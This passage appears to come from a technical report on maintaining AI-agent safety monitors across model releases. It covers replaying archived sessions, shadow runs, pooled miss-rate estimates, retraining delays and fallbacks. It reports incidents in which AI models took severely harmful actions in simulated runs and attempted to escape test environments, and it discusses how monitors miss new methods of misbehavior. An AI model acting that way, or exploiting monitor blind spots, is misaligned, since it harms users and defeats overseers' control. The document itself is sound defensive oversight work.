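Replacing an agent can also make the monitor's miss rate jump suddenly, because every copy of the agent changes at once. Card fraud usually changes over weeks, as thieves adopt a new method one by one. A bank rarely knows the date of a sudden change, but a developer knows when it will replace the agent and can prepare.

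To use that advantage, the developer has to record which agent version and which monitor version produced each session and score. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives each case *i* a time o_i at which its label arrives, with o_i = ∞ if it never does. Adding the agent's version v_i gives the labels available for version v at time t:

labels for v at time t = all labeled cases with v_i = v and o_i ≤ t

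For a new version this set is empty on the first day, however many labels the developer has for older ones.

### Running a new monitor on old sessions

A monitor only reads sessions, so a developer can run a new monitor on archived sessions and compare its scores with the known labels. Anthropic did this with several newer monitors on the transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents.

Archived cases can favor the old monitor in a comparison, because most confirmed cases come from its alerts. Suppose the archive contains the 160 bad sessions that the old monitor flagged in one month. The old monitor catches all 160 by definition. A new monitor that is just as good, with 80% recall and mistakes unrelated to the old monitor's, would catch only 128 and look much worse. A fair test needs bad sessions that the developer found without either monitor, for instance from user reports.

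It should also count gains and losses separately. Suppose the developer has 100 such sessions, of which the old monitor catches 70 and the new one 80:

| New monitor catches, old one misses | Old monitor catches, new one misses | Chance of so large a gap if the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1% |
| 25 | 15 | 15% |

The net gain is 10 sessions in both rows, but only the first is good evidence of an improvement. In the second, the new monitor misses 15 cases that the old one caught, and reviewers should check whether those cases have something in common. A language model can classify the same session differently from one run to the next, so the developer should replay the archive several times.

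Replay is less reliable if the old monitor blocked actions. The agent's actions after a block depended on that block, so the developer can compare the monitors only up to the first action on which they disagree.

### Running both monitors on live sessions

An archive can't show how a new monitor handles current work. In a shadow run, the new monitor scores live sessions alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its alerts. Reviewers then read sessions that only one of the two flagged. They don't need to find the sessions that both missed, because those count equally against each monitor:

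difference in bad sessions caught = bad sessions only the new monitor flags − bad sessions only the old one flags

In the running example, suppose that over a month each monitor flags about 5,000 sessions that the other doesn't. Of the sessions flagged only by the new monitor, 30 are bad, compared with 10 of those flagged only by the old one. The new monitor therefore catches 180 bad sessions instead of 160, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. After a week, the counts would be about 7 and 2, and two equally good monitors would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time.

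Reviewers already read the old monitor's alerts, so the only extra sessions to review are the 5,000 that only the new monitor flagged. The team can audit 3,000 sessions a month, and a random sample of that size would contain about 18 bad ones, enough for a rough estimate. These reviews also serve as audits of the old monitor, since it had flagged none of those sessions. But the comparison takes a month and each agent is used for only seven weeks, so the next agent may arrive soon after the comparison ends.

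The developer should avoid replacing the agent and the monitor on the same day. If confirmed alerts then fell, nobody could tell which replacement was responsible. Keeping the old monitor in a shadow run for a new agent's first few weeks would help separate the two effects.

### Why a new agent can't be tested the same way

Replaying an old session for a new agent shows what the new agent would do next after another agent's actions, but not whether it would have taken those actions itself.

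Anthropic replayed transcripts from three of its incidents, stopping each just before a harmful step and letting other models take the next turn. On the transcript from Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 always did. On another model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. It also did severe harm in 31% of the simulated runs described earlier, which it worked through from the start, so the first replay alone would have made it look far safer. Anthropic warns that such replays don't reliably predict how a model will behave on its own.

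A new agent therefore has to produce new sessions. The developer can give it staged tasks before release, then let it handle a small random share of real sessions while the old version handles the rest. Because both versions work at the same time on similar tasks, a difference between them can't be due to weekends or new customers.

A small release quickly shows whether the monitor raises more false alerts on the new agent. In the running example, 5% of a week's sessions is about 12,000, which would normally produce about 60 false alerts, so a doubled false positive rate would be obvious. But only two or three of those sessions would normally be bad, so the developer would learn almost nothing about misses.

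### Borrowing miss rates from earlier versions

Partial pooling combines a developer's limited data on a new agent with its data on earlier ones. Suppose the monitor's miss rate on earlier versions averaged 20%. The new version misbehaves in 10 sessions of staged testing, and the monitor misses 5 of them. Those 10 sessions alone give a miss rate of 50%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 81%.

The pooled estimate lies between 20% and 50%. If μ is the average miss rate for earlier versions and τ is how much the true rate typically varies between versions (its standard deviation), a common formula is:

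pooled miss rate = (misses + m · μ) / (n + m), where m = μ(1 − μ) / τ² − 1

Here n is the number of bad sessions from the new version, and m is the number of sessions that past experience counts for. The more versions have differed in the past, the less that experience counts:

| Variation between versions (τ) | m | Pooled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 | 24% |
| 10 points | 15 | 32% |
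| 20 points | 3 | 43% |

With a τ of 10 points, the 95% interval runs from 16% to 51%, about half as wide as the interval without pooling. The developer has to estimate τ from the few versions it has released, using the same kind of staged tasks each time, so that estimate is also uncertain.

Pooling assumes that the new version is another draw from the same population as the old ones. Anthropic's simulated tests show how that assumption can fail, although they measured how often models did harm, not how often a monitor missed it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 21%, 27%, 22% and 39% for four models with lower version numbers. If a developer had seen only 10 runs of Mythos 5, 8 of them harmful, pooling would have given an estimate of about 40%, half the true rate.

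A simple check would have caught this. If Mythos 5 had been a typical draw from the same population as those four models, the chance of 8 or more harmful runs out of 10 would have been less than 1 in 200. When a new version's results conflict this strongly with past ones, the developer should stop pooling the two and rely on the new results alone.

### What the delay in deployment costs

A developer that knows its monitor needs retraining still has to train, test and approve the new one. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, measured the effect of such a delay at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Using 1,093,587 transactions from 5.6 years, they built a classifier similar to the bank's own that decides whether to accept or refuse a transaction. Labels took 10 days to arrive and the bank's quality checks took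 another 28, so a retrained classifier went into use 38 days after the decision to retrain.

The researchers compared never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining when one of 15 drift detectors raised an alarm. They scored each approach with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The best approach scored 0.5909 without label delays and 0.5871 with them. That small difference amounts to about 1,100 transactions by the researchers' rule of thumb. Ignoring the delays overstated retraining's ability to offset drift by as much as 40%.

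The delays also changed which detector did best, so a developer that compares retraining strategies without delays may choose the wrong strategy. Halving the 28-day delay improved the results, and doubling it made them worse. On a data set of electricity prices, which change faster, no retraining schedule with the full 38-day delay did better than never retraining.

The same delays would leave little time to use a retrained monitor. If an agent is in use for 49 days, a monitor retrained on its first day of sessions could be deployed on day 38, with 11 days left. If the developer waited for two weeks of sessions, the new monitor would be ready on day 52, after the agent had been replaced. AI developers may work faster than a bank. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) puts the usual lag between detecting drift and deploying a repaired model at hours to weeks.

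Studies disagree about whether to retrain on a schedule or wait for an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated models that could be retrained only a limited number of times and faced a sudden change. After the change, accuracy was 70% with a fixed schedule, about 62% with either of two kinds of alarm, and 49% with no retraining. One kind of alarm often used up its retrainings on noise before the change came. On card fraud data, the other kind did so in 51 of 54 trial setups.

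In Dasari's simulations, every label arrived immediately. At the Luxembourg bank, where labels were delayed, the best detector beat a fixed schedule of 136 retrainings with only 32, although fixed schedules did best when the bank was limited to seven retrainings or fewer. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) also reports that a learned policy beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates when labels were late. Such a policy has to learn from many past decisions, but a developer with a release every seven weeks makes only about seven a year.

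A known release date makes this choice easier, because the developer can plan its checks around the release and save its retraining effort for afterward. With a fixed schedule, some retraining happens before anything has changed, and an alarm may come late or not at all.

### A maintenance schedule

The schedule below is for the running example, which has a million sessions a month, a release every seven weeks, and time for 3,000 reviews a month on top of the alerts. The schedule as a whole is a proposal, and the last column gives the evidence for each part.

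| When | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Compares alert counts and scores with the same weekday in earlier weeks, by agent version and type of task | Tested on payments and loans, but rarely reveals misses |
| Weekly | Audits about 650 random unflagged sessions, more of them near the threshold | Tested on stored data, where errors were far more common |
| Monthly | Updates the count of late reports for each agent version and adjusts the scores if the base rate has changed | Standard practice in insurance and tested on fraud data, but a proposal for agents |
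| At each agent release | Runs staged tasks, releases to 5% of sessions first, and starts a fresh count of audits | Anthropic has used staged tasks to compare models; the rest is a proposal |
| At each monitor release | Replays archived sessions, then runs both monitors for a month | Anthropic has used replay; the shadow run is a proposal |

The weekly audits leave about 150 reviews a month for following up drift alarms. The audit count must restart at each release because clean audits of the old agent don't show that the monitor works on the new one. Each version gets about 4,550 audits in its seven weeks. Even if all are clean, the monitor could be missing up to about 650 bad sessions a month, so the developer also needs the other checks.

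It should decide before each release what results will trigger a response. Once a new agent is in use, staff have reasons to explain a bad sign away, and Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks. In the running example, the triggers might be:

- **Confirmed alerts.** Reviewers normally confirm about 75 bad sessions in two weeks. A count below 55 or above 95 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If half of the bad sessions began to use a method the monitor can't see, the count would fall below 55 more than 99% of the time.
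- **A miss with a low score.** In two normal weeks, the chance that random audits find a bad session outside the top 1% of unflagged scores is about 1%. With the new method it is about 11%, so this trigger will usually stay silent, but a single case is strong evidence.
- **Staged tasks.** The pooled miss rate for the new version exceeds 30%.

A fall in confirmed alerts could also mean the new agent behaves better. The developer should assume the monitor has become less effective until staged tasks or a held-out monitor show otherwise.

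Retraining is only one possible response to a replaced agent or monitor. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) studies threshold rules for choosing whether to do nothing, recalibrate, retrain, or both recalibrate and retrain. It tests them only on credit risk, but the approach suits a monitor because recalibration is usually much quicker than retraining.

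Until the repair is ready, the developer needs a fallback. Lowering the threshold takes effect immediately, but it adds false alerts and helps only if the new agent's misbehavior scores just slightly lower than the old agent's did. *Operating Imperfect AI* recommends keeping spare human capacity for such periods, as companies hold extra stock in case a supplier fails.

Another fallback is to ask people to approve risky actions. Claude Code switches to manual approval after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, also having a person approve every command would have reduced the monitor's misses only from 116 to 110. Approval may work better if the developer reserves it for a few serious actions, or asks users to approve a whole plan, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands.

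The safest fallback is to withhold the risky work or bring back the previous agent. After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its higher-risk training. It resumed most of this work after adding safeguards, including a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, but kept some training tasks on hold until people could review them. A developer can also set conditions for resuming in advance, for example by keeping risky actions switched off until the repaired monitor catches an agreed share of new staged cases.
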